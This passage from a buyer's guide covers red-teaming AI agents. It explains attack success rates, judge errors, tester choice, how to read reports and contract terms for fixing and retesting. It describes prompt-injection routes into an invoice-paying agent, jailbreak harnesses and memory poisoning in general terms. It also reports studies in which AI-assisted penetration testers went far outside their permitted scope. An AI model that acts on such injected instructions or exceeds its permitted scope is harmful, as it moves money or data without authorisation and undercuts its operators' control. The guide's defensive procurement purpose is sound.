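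Error rates can also differ between products. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' answers to exam questions and found a case where applying the same correction to both made the better model look worse.

False alarms add up when testers count a goal as reached after any flagged attempt. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate and 50 tries per goal would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as reached, if its errors were independent. Missed successes weaken a clean result. If the judge catches only half of the successful attacks, 300 clean attempts provide about as much evidence as 150 would with a judge that misses none, and the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 1% to 2%.

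Buyers of agents can often avoid the problem, because the attacks they fear leave evidence. The retailer can check its payment records, and the hospital can check whether a unique phrase from an invented patient's file reached an outside mailbox.

### Counting harm instead of compliance

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, propose counting only attacks that do real harm. Their harness used five copies of a language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, each with its own strategy, such as role-play or disguised wording. The copies shared a memory of what had worked, and the harness combined and altered the best attacks over 15 rounds. Across three tasks (instructions for explosives, a phishing email and hacking a computer), it made 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

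| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to an AI judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Effective Harm Rate | 45.8% (103 of 225) | 0% (0 of 225) |

To calculate the Effective Harm Rate, one researcher read every answer that the judge had marked as a success and counted only those that gave specific, usable means of causing harm. Many of the Claude answers marked as successes were refusals in the format the attacker had requested. A buyer who rejected any model with a judged success rate above 30% would have rejected both models without learning how different they were.

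The 0% result for Claude is uncertain because one person judged each attack once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders with a looser definition of harm also rated GPT-4o much worse, but they put Claude's rate between 1.9% and 11.6%. A buyer also can't apply the 3/n rule to the 225 failed attacks and conclude that the true rate is below 1.3%, because the attacks were derived from one another and covered only three tasks. Newer models had replaced both tested models by mid-2026.

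Riegler and colleagues want procurement standards to require figures based on real harm, evaluation code that others can audit, and a statement of which component produced the result. They support the last demand with a second experiment, in which a similar harness found all nine flaws planted in a small program. When they removed the harness's hand-written parts, the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws. The source of a result matters for defences too, since a vendor's low attack success rate may come from a filter that the buyer's version doesn't include.

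The Effective Harm Rate as defined wouldn't suit the retailer, because its agent could pay a fraudster without writing anything dangerous. The retailer has to write its own definition of harm, such as "money reached an account that is not on file".

### Setting an acceptance threshold

A buyer can accept a low attack success rate for harm that it can undo. It needs to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make before somebody stops them, and decide what overall chance of a successful attack it will accept.

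Suppose the retailer worries that a genuine supplier will trick the agent into paying a bill twice. The retailer can usually recover the money, so it accepts a 10% chance of this happening at least once in 50 attempts. That allows a success rate of about 0.21% per attempt, which takes about 1,420 clean attempts to demonstrate. If the retailer blocks a supplier after five suspicious bills, the allowed rate rises to 2.1%, and 143 clean attempts are enough. Better monitoring can replace a lot of testing, as long as the attacker can't return under another name.

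The two sides should fix the number of attempts before the test starts, so that nobody can stop when the results happen to suit them. They also need a rule for what happens if an attack succeeds. To show that the attack success rate is below 1%, the testers need 299 attempts with no successes or 473 with one.

For other outcomes, one confirmed successful attack should fail the product, however many attempts it took. The hospital can't accept a stranger's email causing a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, for example. This rule needs a minimum amount of testing, because otherwise the easiest way to pass is to test very little.

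Even then, a test with no successful attacks doesn't rule out risk. Testers would need about 300,000 clean attempts to show a rate below one in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms that are rare enough, buyers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. For the retailer, that could be a payment system that refuses any account not on file, regardless of the agent's instructions.

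The retailer's thresholds might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Outcome | Acceptance rule | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to an account not on file | No confirmed success | Four weeks of adaptive attacks by three testers, plus direct attacks on the payment limit |
| A genuine supplier gets paid twice | At most 0.21% of attempts | 1,420 varied attempts, if none succeeds |
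| The agent marks a false invoice as urgent but doesn't pay it | At most 5% of attempts | 59 varied attempts, if none succeeds |

(Severity scores can help a buyer sort outcomes into these groups, and a later section covers how to write the thresholds into a contract.)

### Comparing vendors

Published rates are rarely a good way to choose between vendors, because they usually come from different attacks, attempt budgets, judges and settings. They may also measure something the buyer doesn't care about. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests and found that many were harmless, including one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The tested models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack.

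Two vendors' results may not be comparable even if the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each system reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it counts more failed attacks as successes on the first and misses more successful attacks on the second.

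For a fair comparison, the retailer would have one team test both products, each with its planned launch settings, using the same goals, time and number of attempts. The testers would adapt their attacks to each product, since reusing attacks written for the first would make the second look safer. They would use one definition of success and check any automated judge's verdicts by hand for each product.

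If attackers succeed 12 times in 300 attempts against one product and 18 times in 300 against the other, the rates are 4% and 6%, but chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the testers would need about 1,900 independent attempts on each product. If that costs too much, the retailer can treat the two products as tied on this measure and prefer the one that lets it set a firm limit on payments.

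## Who should run the test, and how can a buyer judge the report?

If a product could do serious harm, the buyer should choose and pay an outside firm to test the final system, with access that the vendor provides. Other testers are still useful because some can see more of the product and others cost much less. The buyer can judge any test only if the report shows what the testers tried.

### Six kinds of tester

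Suppose the furniture retailer has settled on one invoice agent and now has to decide who should attack it.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Cost to the buyer | Reasons to find or overlook problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | Everything, all year | Knows the product, but may share its designers' assumptions | None directly | Wants to prevent a breach, and also to launch on time |
| Firm the vendor pays | Whatever the vendor grants, often a lot | Varies | None directly | Wants the vendor's next contract |
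| Firm the buyer pays | Only what the vendor agrees to | Varies, but the buyer chooses | High | Wants to look worth its fee, so may inflate small flaws |
| Government body | Sometimes privileged | Often high | None, if it tests the product at all | Has no sale at stake, but follows its own priorities |
| Bug bounty | An outsider's | From beginners to leading specialists | A reward per flaw, plus staff to check reports | Earns money only from flaws, so quick ones come first |
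| Automated tool | Whatever its operator connects | Tireless but uneven | Low per run | Depends on who built it and who reads the output |

A vendor that pays for outside tests could also commission three and show buyers only the most flattering report. The retailer should therefore ask for a list of every outside test of the product in the past two years, with dates and testers' names, before asking for any one report.

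Some conditions proposed for audits of AI developers also suit smaller tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on the outcome. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor own no shares in the company under audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. Even if the retailer hires the testing firm itself, it should ask whether the firm works for the vendor or hopes to sell the repairs.

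The American and British government AI institutes choose what they test, and a buyer such as a furniture retailer can't order a test from them. Tests they sponsor can also have commercial sponsors. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers co-sponsored the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The organisers hid the models' names from participants to reduce bias.

The project behind cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices, stopped paying bug bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed it, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Submission forms and attempts to detect AI-written text hadn't helped. People can still report flaws without payment, and the project has seen no drop in the number of reports. A small vendor that opens a bounty needs someone to read the submissions, or a serious report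 may go unread among hundreds of worthless ones.

### People and automated testers

The best-known comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. They scored each finding for technical difficulty and severity, and counted only the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS.

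One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people, and nine of its 11 findings were valid. It cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues derive from an average American tester's salary. The $18 an hour quoted in the study's summary is for a cheaper version that came seventh. Five of that version's 11 findings were invalid, while eight of the ten people submitted no invalid findings.

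The people and the agent missed different things. Eight people found a way to run commands on Windows machines through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS couldn't operate the graphical screen and reported some minor flaws there instead. No person got into one old server, because their browsers wouldn't load its page, but ARTEMIS broke in from the command line. ARTEMIS also reported some failed logins as successful because it misread the server's response.

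This was a small study, and ten hours is short for a penetration test. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, and today's are much stronger, so a repeat would probably favour the agents more.

In a larger experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Automation*, 2026) matched 40 testers in pairs by experience and gave one tester in each pair a coding agent built on a language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network. Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent by itself.

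| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | The agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average severity score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found a flaw inside the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | 8 in total | 505 in total | 73 |

The agent working alone made the most findings, so a buyer who judged by their number would have chosen it. It got into the outer network, as every human tester did, but no further. People with AI got further, though someone working without AI had the highest individual score. The group without AI also made 16 findings that the group with AI missed, including ten of high severity and one critical.

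The last row shows that 15 of the 20 people with AI went outside the permitted scope, compared with two of those without it. This should worry anyone whose test copy sits near live systems. Four people accounted for most of the 505 actions, but the difference remained when Yu and colleagues excluded them. The retailer would be safer blocking the test machines from reaching anything else than relying on written instructions to the agent.

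Both studies concern ordinary networks, not AI products. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of work, or roughly $139 an hour, to attack AI agents in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Of the experts' 2,894 attack strategies, 386 worked against at least one model. At that hourly rate, the 60 tester-days in the retailer's plan would cost about $67,000.

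Zhang and colleagues then pooled the experts' attacks with those from two automated methods. On GPT-5.4 mini, without the defence they were studying, the experts' attacks succeeded in 47.6% of the test cases and the pooled attacks in 83.3%. The pooled attacks did no better than the experts' alone on GPT-5.5 (19.0%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (14.3%). That may be because nobody had aimed the automated methods at those two models. The sets of test cases also differed slightly, but the gap on GPT-5.4 mini is too large for that to explain.

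Other recent results favour automation. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI that wrote new attacks for scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Its attacks succeeded more often on average than the human ones, although the paper notes in a footnote that this doesn't make it better than people in every case. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites results from 1,674 participants in 30 challenges, where automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. That difference may simply reflect greater skill among people who can automate an attack.

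Automated tests can be cheap. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent took over four of the five machines on a practice network for about $28.50. In a live hacking competition in 2025, the same agent solved all eight easy and medium machines but neither of the two hardest. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that buyers who choose such agents by scores on single-goal exercises may get one that fails silently on a realistic target with many flaws.

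The retailer can run an automated attacker after every change to the product and save its specialists for attacks that need several steps or knowledge of how accountants work. It should also have a person reproduce every serious finding before the vendor's engineers start work on it.

### How OWASP separates real testing from packaged prompts

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (February 2026) is a guide to choosing testers. It covers both consultancies and automated tools, and is partly meant to help buyers recognise "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the signs that OWASP tells buyers to look for.

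| Good signs | Bad signs |
|---|---|
| Conversations of several turns that another tester can reproduce | A stock library of jailbreaks that the firm presents as its own work |
| Tests written for this product, with findings that are new | Claims of one-click testing or complete coverage |
| Reports that connect each technical failure to business harm | A score with no explanation of how the firm calculated it |
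| A person checks every severe finding | Tests that look only at the model's words and ignore its tool calls |
| Experience with systems that remember earlier sessions | |

OWASP sorts products into two classes. "Simple" systems include chatbots, staff assistants and tools that answer questions from internal documents. OWASP expects testers to hold long hostile conversations with these systems, adopt false identities, and manipulate the documents the systems retrieve. Testers should also repeat their attempts. Suitable measures include how often jailbreaks succeed and how severe the leaks are.

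"Advanced" systems can act, remember or work with other agents. For these systems, testers should try to plant false memories, pass harmful instructions from one agent to another, and get an ordinary user's agent to call an administrator's tool. They should also measure how often the agent makes unsafe tool calls. The retailer's invoice agent belongs in this class, so a firm that offers only to jailbreak it would be offering the wrong kind of test.

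The German testing firm usd argues in its review, *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), that the division can mislead, because a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. usd also thinks the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites, apps and permissions around the AI. usd sells tests by human specialists, so it has a commercial interest in the criticism of tools. The other two objections are right, and a buyer can address them by classifying the product by the data and systems it can reach.

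OWASP also wants testers to provide safe environments for destructive actions and logs that let someone replay an attack step by step. Buyers should ask how long the testers keep their data and whether any of it goes to another company's model. The question about models now applies to nearly every firm. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, and 95% had used language models in this work during the previous year.

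The retailer can check for some of these signs before hiring a firm. It can give each firm a two-page description of the invoice agent and ask how the firm would try to steal money through the agent. A good firm will ask where the agent gets suppliers' bank details, while a firm with a packaged product will probably send its brochure. The retailer can also ask for an old report with the client's name removed, and for an example of what the testers did after their first attack failed.

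A stronger check is to plant a flaw in the test copy. For instance, the retailer could let the agent accept new bank details from one supplier without approval, and see whether the testers notice. If they miss it, a clean result on the rest of the product deserves less trust. One planted flaw is a small sample, and the retailer must remove it after the test.

### Accreditation and ownership

CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, launched two AI accreditations in the summer of 2026, and buyers could easily confuse them. The one Simpson (2026) announced on 28 July covers firms that use AI in penetration tests, so a firm can hold it without ever having tested an AI product. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to receive it.

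The retailer would want the other one, "Security Testing of AI", which CREST launched in August. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls, tools and evidence for its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). The standard covers the whole system, including data sources, memory, tools and the software that acts on the AI's output. Firms must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time.

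Accreditation is a sensible way to shorten a list of bidders, but it has the same weakness as the vendor certificates: CREST assesses the firm, not each test. An accredited firm can still send its least experienced staff for three days, so the retailer should ask who will do the work and which systems they have broken into before. A small firm with a good specialist may also lack accreditation, especially while the scheme is so new.

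With automated tools, independence is also a question of who owns them. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, which makes a widely used open-source tool for attacking AI applications. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the tool would stay open source and continue to support other companies' models. They reported 130,000 active developers a month and users at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

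The sale gives OpenAI a say in which attacks Promptfoo includes, how it scores them and which come first, while OpenAI also sells products that customers test with it. This doesn't make Promptfoo's results wrong. Anyone can read the open-source code, and closer access to OpenAI's models may lead to better tests. But a bias could arise without any bad intent, for example if OpenAI's engineers fix whatever Promptfoo finds and rival developers don't. OpenAI's models would then do better on Promptfoo's tests than against a new attacker.

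If the retailer is comparing an agent built on an OpenAI model with one built on a rival's, it shouldn't rely on Promptfoo alone. It could add a tool with a different owner and some attacks written by its own testers. The tool's owner hardly matters when the retailer is checking whether last month's flaw has come back.

### How to read a report

A reader should look at the limits of the test before the findings, because a clean result means little if the reader doesn't know those limits. The retailer can work through eight questions.

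1. **Version.** Did the testers attack the version the retailer will use, with the same model, instructions, filters and permissions?
2. **Scope.** Which routes into the product did they try, and could any of the retailer's unacceptable outcomes happen by another route?
3. **Access.** What did the testers know, and which accounts did they have?
4. **Days.** How many days did they spend attacking, as opposed to setting up and writing?
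5. **Attempts.** How many different attacks did they try, how often did they repeat each one, and did they adapt after failures?
6. **Findings with proof.** Could an engineer repeat each attack from the description, and is there evidence of the harm itself, such as an entry in the payment log?
7. **What they didn't try.** Did they run out of time or lack access anywhere?
8. **Retest.** Did the same testers attack the repaired version, and did they try new variations?

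Both of the extracts below are invented. The first is uninformative:

> We performed a comprehensive AI red-team assessment of the invoice platform, using over 5,000 attack prompts aligned with leading industry frameworks. The platform demonstrated strong resilience, with a 99.2% block rate. We identified no critical vulnerabilities and shared minor recommendations with the engineering team.

A 99.2% block rate on 5,000 prompts means that about 40 got through, and a reader can't tell from the rate what those 40 did. A system with "no critical vulnerabilities" may still have several high-severity ones. The testers may also have typed all the prompts into a chat window without sending the system any invoices.

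The second extract is informative:

> From 5 to 30 October 2026, three testers spent 60 tester-days on build 4.2.1, with the launch filters on. We had the standing instructions, tool definitions, logs and a junior accountant's login. We sent 1,460 invoices by email, based on 38 tricks, and changed our approach after failures. Finding 1 (high severity) was that the agent copied bank details from the invoice when the supplier's record contained none. In 9 of 40 attempts, test money reached an account we controlled (payment log in Appendix B). An attacker needs an email address and the name of a supplier with no bank details on record. The vendor removed the agent's permission to add bank details in build 4.2.3. On 12 November we repeated the 40 attempts and added 60 new variations, and none succeeded. We did not test invoices uploaded through the mobile app. We suspect that credit notes offer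 a similar route, but we ran out of time to test them.

This product is probably the safer purchase, even though its report looks worse. The retailer knows what went wrong and that the fix removes a permission, which is more convincing than 100 failed attempts alone. It also knows to focus its own few days of testing on credit notes and the mobile app. If the vendor is already selling build 4.5, the retailer should ask what has changed since the retest.

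A half-hour call with the testers, without the vendor's sales staff, is often as useful as the report. The retailer could ask the testers what they would have tried with another week and whether the vendor asked them to remove or soften anything.

### When the vendor won't share the full report

Vendors have some good reasons to keep reports private. An attacker could use a detailed report to repeat an attack, perhaps rewording it to get past a fix. The report may also contain another customer's details or information that the model's developer shared in confidence. Vendors also worry that a customer will quote an old finding in a lawsuit. Some vendors might withhold a report only because it is embarrassing, and an outsider can't easily tell whether that is the reason.

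The cheapest of several compromises is a summary letter, which the testers should write and sign. A useful letter answers the eight questions above and gives the number of findings at each severity, including those still open, but omits the attack text. If the vendor's marketing department writes the letter, the retailer may get something like the first extract.

In a reading room, the retailer's specialist reads the full report in the vendor's office or on a locked screen and takes no copies. This suits a sensitive report, but the specialist has to know what to look for, because there may be no second visit. Under a confidentiality agreement, the retailer receives its own copy, perhaps without the exact wording of attacks that still work. The agreement should let the retailer show the copy to its own testers, who can then avoid repeating the same work. (The buyer's right to see reports belongs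 in the contract, which the next section covers.)

If the vendor refuses all of these, the retailer should record that it has no evidence rather than assume a pass. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly recommends letting official evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Otherwise a company could get a better result by withholding information.

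### Protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers whom nobody hired find some serious flaws, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that these researchers may lose their accounts or face legal threats for probing a model. It cites calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Without that promise, careful researchers may stay away from a product, though criminals have no reason to.

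The law only partly protects good-faith security researchers. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge them with computer hacking. Companies can still sue them or close their accounts, and other countries have their own laws.

A vendor can provide much of the missing protection by publishing a disclosure policy. The professionals in the study by Lin and colleagues worked under a university policy that gave them safe-harbour protection and prohibited seriously disruptive or destructive actions. For an AI product, the policy should state that manipulating the model's behaviour counts as security research, since older policies may cover only flaws in code. It should also tell researchers to use their own accounts and invented data, and to stop once they have proved that a flaw exists.

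The invoice agent's vendor can't promise safe harbour on behalf of the company whose model it rents, so it should either get that company's agreement or state that the policy doesn't bind that company. The retailer doesn't want strangers emailing false invoices to an agent that pays real money. It could ask the vendor to offer researchers a public test copy with an imaginary bank account and publish an address for reporting what they find.

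## What should the contract say about testing, fixing and retesting?

The contract should let the buyer run test attacks on the product in the form the buyer will use, set deadlines for the vendor to fix serious vulnerabilities, and include penalties for missed deadlines. Without these terms, the vendor can refuse the buyer's requests for tests or repairs.

Suppose the furniture retailer has picked its invoice agent and receives the vendor's draft contract. The draft promises "industry-standard" security measures and refers to the vendor's certificates. Even if the retailer lost money, it would struggle to prove that the vendor had broken that promise. The contract needs dates, numbers and named people. The figures suggested for the retailer are illustrative, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording.

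### Testing, and reading other people's tests

Without a right to test, an attack on the vendor's product may breach the vendor's terms of use, and in some countries the law. Vendors usually object that testers could disturb other customers or learn trade secrets. A separate copy and a confidentiality agreement deal with most of that:

> The buyer and its chosen assessor may test the service, by hand or with automated tools, before acceptance, after any change listed in Schedule 2, and once a year. The vendor will supply a separate copy with the same model, instructions, filters and permissions as the live service. The vendor will obtain any consent needed from the model's developer and the hosting company.

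The last sentence gives the vendor this job because the retailer has no contract with either company. If the developer refuses, the retailer should find out before it signs, while it can still choose another product. The vendor can reasonably ask for a week's notice and the testers' names. It has less reason to ask for advance approval of each attack, since it could then block those attacks without fixing anything else.

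The retailer also wants to know what other testers found. The contract can entitle the retailer to a summary letter signed by the testers after every outside test, so that the vendor can't choose which results to show. It can also let the retailer read the full report under supervision on request.

### Acceptance

Acceptance is when the buyer agrees that the vendor has delivered what it sold, and the last payment is normally due then. Vendors object that a clever tester can always find another flaw, so an open-ended test could delay payment forever.

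The contract should set the required outcomes, the testing effort and the last day of testing in advance. The retailer attaches its table of thresholds to the contract. If three testers have attacked the agent for four weeks and no money has reached an account that isn't on file, it passes on that point, even if the testers have 20 minor complaints. If the vendor delivers the test copy late, the last day moves back by the same number of days.

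The retailer might hold back 20% of the first year's fee until the agent passes. It can also accept part of the product, so the agent could start by preparing payments for an accountant to release while the vendor fixes the function that makes payments without an accountant.

### Deadlines for fixes

A vendor can know about a flaw for a long time without fixing it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix.

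The figure may overstate the problem. Some reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. The maintainers also weren't bound by contractual deadlines, as the retailer's vendor can be. But AI has made finding flaws inexpensive, and a test of the invoice agent could easily give the vendor's engineers more than a month's work, so the contract has to set the order in which they fix flaws.

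| Severity | Example | Make it safe within | Close the route within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A stranger's invoice sends money to an account not on file | 24 hours | 14 days |
| High | One supplier can obtain another's bank details | 3 days | 28 days |
| Medium | A false invoice jumps the queue but the agent doesn't pay it | No separate deadline | 90 days |
| Low | The agent reveals harmless parts of its instructions | No separate deadline | Next regular release |

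The 14-day and 28-day deadlines match those Gekker and colleagues suggested for red-team findings. "Make it safe" can mean a crude measure, such as switching off automatic payments.

A vendor will probably object that it can't promise to fix prompt injection in 14 days, because the model belongs to another company and nobody has a complete fix. The term should therefore require the vendor to close the route to the harm, by any method it chooses. For example, the vendor could remove the agent's permission to add bank details, as in the earlier sample report, without changing the model.

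Many of the arguments are about when deadlines start and who decides severity. Deadlines should run from when the vendor receives a description that lets an engineer repeat the attack. If they run from when the vendor confirms the flaw, a slow confirmation extends them all. CVSS scores can vary a lot even between honest scorers, so the retailer does better to define severity by outcomes like those in the table and have the outside assessor settle disputes within three days.

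A flaw should count as fixed only after the system passes a retest that includes new variations of the attack. The original testing budget can cover the first retest, and the vendor can pay for any further retests needed because a fix failed. This split addresses vendors' worry about paying for endless retests and buyers' worry about paying for the vendor's failed repairs.

### What should trigger a new test

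Changes to the product can undo a good result without anyone intending it. The Cloud Security Alliance, in Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers*, calls for assessments "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". A contract needs a more exact list, because vendors tend to think their changes are minor. The retailer's Schedule 2 could look like this:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Smallest sensible retest |
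|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Attacks that used to fail may now work | All earlier attacks, an automated attacker, and five tester-days of new attacks |
| New tool, such as sending email to suppliers | An attacker has a new way to cause harm | Every entry point against the new tool |
| New data source, such as a supplier portal | Strangers have a new way to reach the model | Hostile text in the new source, against every tool |
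| Changed permissions, such as a payment limit of €20,000 instead of €5,000 | The same trick now costs more, or reaches further | Direct attacks on the new limit, and a fresh look at severity |
| Changed instructions or filters | A fix for one attack may reopen another | All earlier attacks, run automatically |

These terms can work even for a vendor that updates its product every week and objects to waiting for a test each time. Changes in the last row need only an automated run, which might take an hour. For changes in the first four rows, the vendor can let the retailer stay on the old version until the test finishes. This is possible for a while because developers often sell dated versions of a model, and the contract should name the exact version.

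The retailer makes some of these changes itself. If it raises the payment limit or connects a new folder, it should pay for the retest, and the vendor shouldn't be liable for a theft that the old settings would have prevented.

### Flaws that turn up later

Suppose another customer's testers discover in May that a credit note can trick the same agent. The retailer needs to know quickly, even though its own test was clean. The vendor can first send a short notice, within 72 hours, that names the affected function and explains how to turn it off. Vendors object that a warning to 300 customers will reach an attacker before the repair is ready, so this notice can leave out the attack itself.

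The vendor should also notify the customer after it has repaired a flaw. A vendor that runs the product on its own servers can fix a flaw without telling anyone, and the retailer would then not know to check April's payments for signs that someone had exploited it. This term is of little use unless the vendor also keeps the logs, for 12 months in the retailer's case.

### Remedies

The retailer's most useful remedy is the right to stop using the agent, and stop paying for it, while a critical flaw remains unfixed. This takes effect within a day and doesn't require going to court. If the flaw is still unfixed 30 days after the deadline, the retailer can leave with its data and a refund for the unused months. Vendors normally refuse unlimited liability for money a fraudster has already taken, since one bad flaw across 300 customers could bankrupt them. A cap of two or three times the annual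 fee is a common compromise, though the retailer should check that its insurance covers the rest.

Penalties should depend on late fixes and concealed flaws. Penalties for the number of findings would only reward the vendor for weak testing.

### The American government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the US government's shared purchasing contracts, has put several of these ideas into a clause called GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which means that contracting officers use it as policy during the slower process of making a formal regulation. It took effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier, and they may add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to include it in a 6 November update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

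The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product in which the language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause is automatically removed from the contract if the contractor uses a language model only inside its own systems. The clause also wouldn't cover a fraud detector without a language model, although an attacker may have good reason to evade the detector.

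The contractor must pass the clause on ("flow-down") to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the language model, if the model processes government data as part of the purchase. The contractor must also use best efforts to vet and oversee these subcontractors. It can show compliance with copies of the subcontracts, signed statements from the subcontractors, and records of its checks.

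Most of the terms that bear on testing come with a time limit.

| Event | What the contractor must do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| It materially violates the clause | Notify the contracting officer | 72 hours |
| A material change weakens guardrails, makes output more biased or degrades performance or truthfulness | Give notice of the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harm found | 7 calendar days after identifying it |
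| It replaces a major version of the model | Use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side | At least 30 calendar days |
| It replaces a minor version | The same | At least 15 calendar days |
| Another company retires the model | Pass on the notice, and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available | 5 business days after receiving the notice |

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy this structure but points out its weaknesses. "Reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so an agency may learn of weaker guardrails after its staff have been using the changed system for weeks. The first draft was stricter about timing. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), a law firm's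 summary of that March version, lists notice "in advance of material changes".

The 30-day window is also short. A full test like the retailer's, with three testers working for four weeks, would take 28 days and leave only two for repairs. An agency would therefore have to run its automated tests on the first day and have its human testers focus on whatever looked worse than before.

When another company owns the model, the contractor doesn't control the date. Zava reports that on 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used all of its five business days would have left its customer with 54 days. OpenAI had also scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November, so a customer relying on it would have had to rebuild its tests while running them.

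The March draft required contractors to report security incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and to send daily updates. The June draft also included a 72-hour notice requirement, according to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts. The reporting duty in the table applies to violations of the clause. A private buyer who copies it should add a definition of an incident, because an outsider can steal data through a prompt injection even when the vendor has met all its obligations.

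### Does the right to run benchmarks reach security?

It probably does, for automated tests. It doesn't clearly entitle an agency to send in human attackers.

The FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes wording that allows the government to carry out automated assessments covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The list grew out of a political argument about slanted answers and doesn't name security. But the last item is very broad and seems to let an agency measure resistance to planted instructions.

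Zava describes the right to test as applying to the system as deployed and configured for its users, with the contractor making best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces. Testing would then include the filters and permissions that a test of the bare model misses.

The word "automated" limits the testing covered. A benchmark of known attacks can miss attacks that skilled people would invent, as CAISI's red teamers demonstrated. An agency could argue that a program which invents and adapts its own attacks is still an automated assessment, and such programs have become very good. That argument would be harder to make for three specialists who write false emails, phone a volunteer and chain the results together. An agency that wants those specialists should write them into the contract separately.

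The clause takes precedence over the contractor's conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, so a contractor couldn't use a standard ban on bypassing safeguards to block an assessment that the clause allows. Flow-down should bind a model developer that handles government data. If the developer only publishes a model and the contractor runs it on its own servers, the developer has no contract that the clause could flow down to.

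The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. It can demand a record of what an agent did, such as its intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved, to the extent that the product records them. That record would be very useful to testers trying to work out why an attack nearly succeeded.

### What industry objected to, and what GSA changed

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, contractors objected to its breadth, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence it gave the government, among other things. In June, GSA narrowed the clause to language models and replaced the rule that contractors use only American AI with a duty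 to maximise the use of models from American companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version also protected trade secrets and required the government to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

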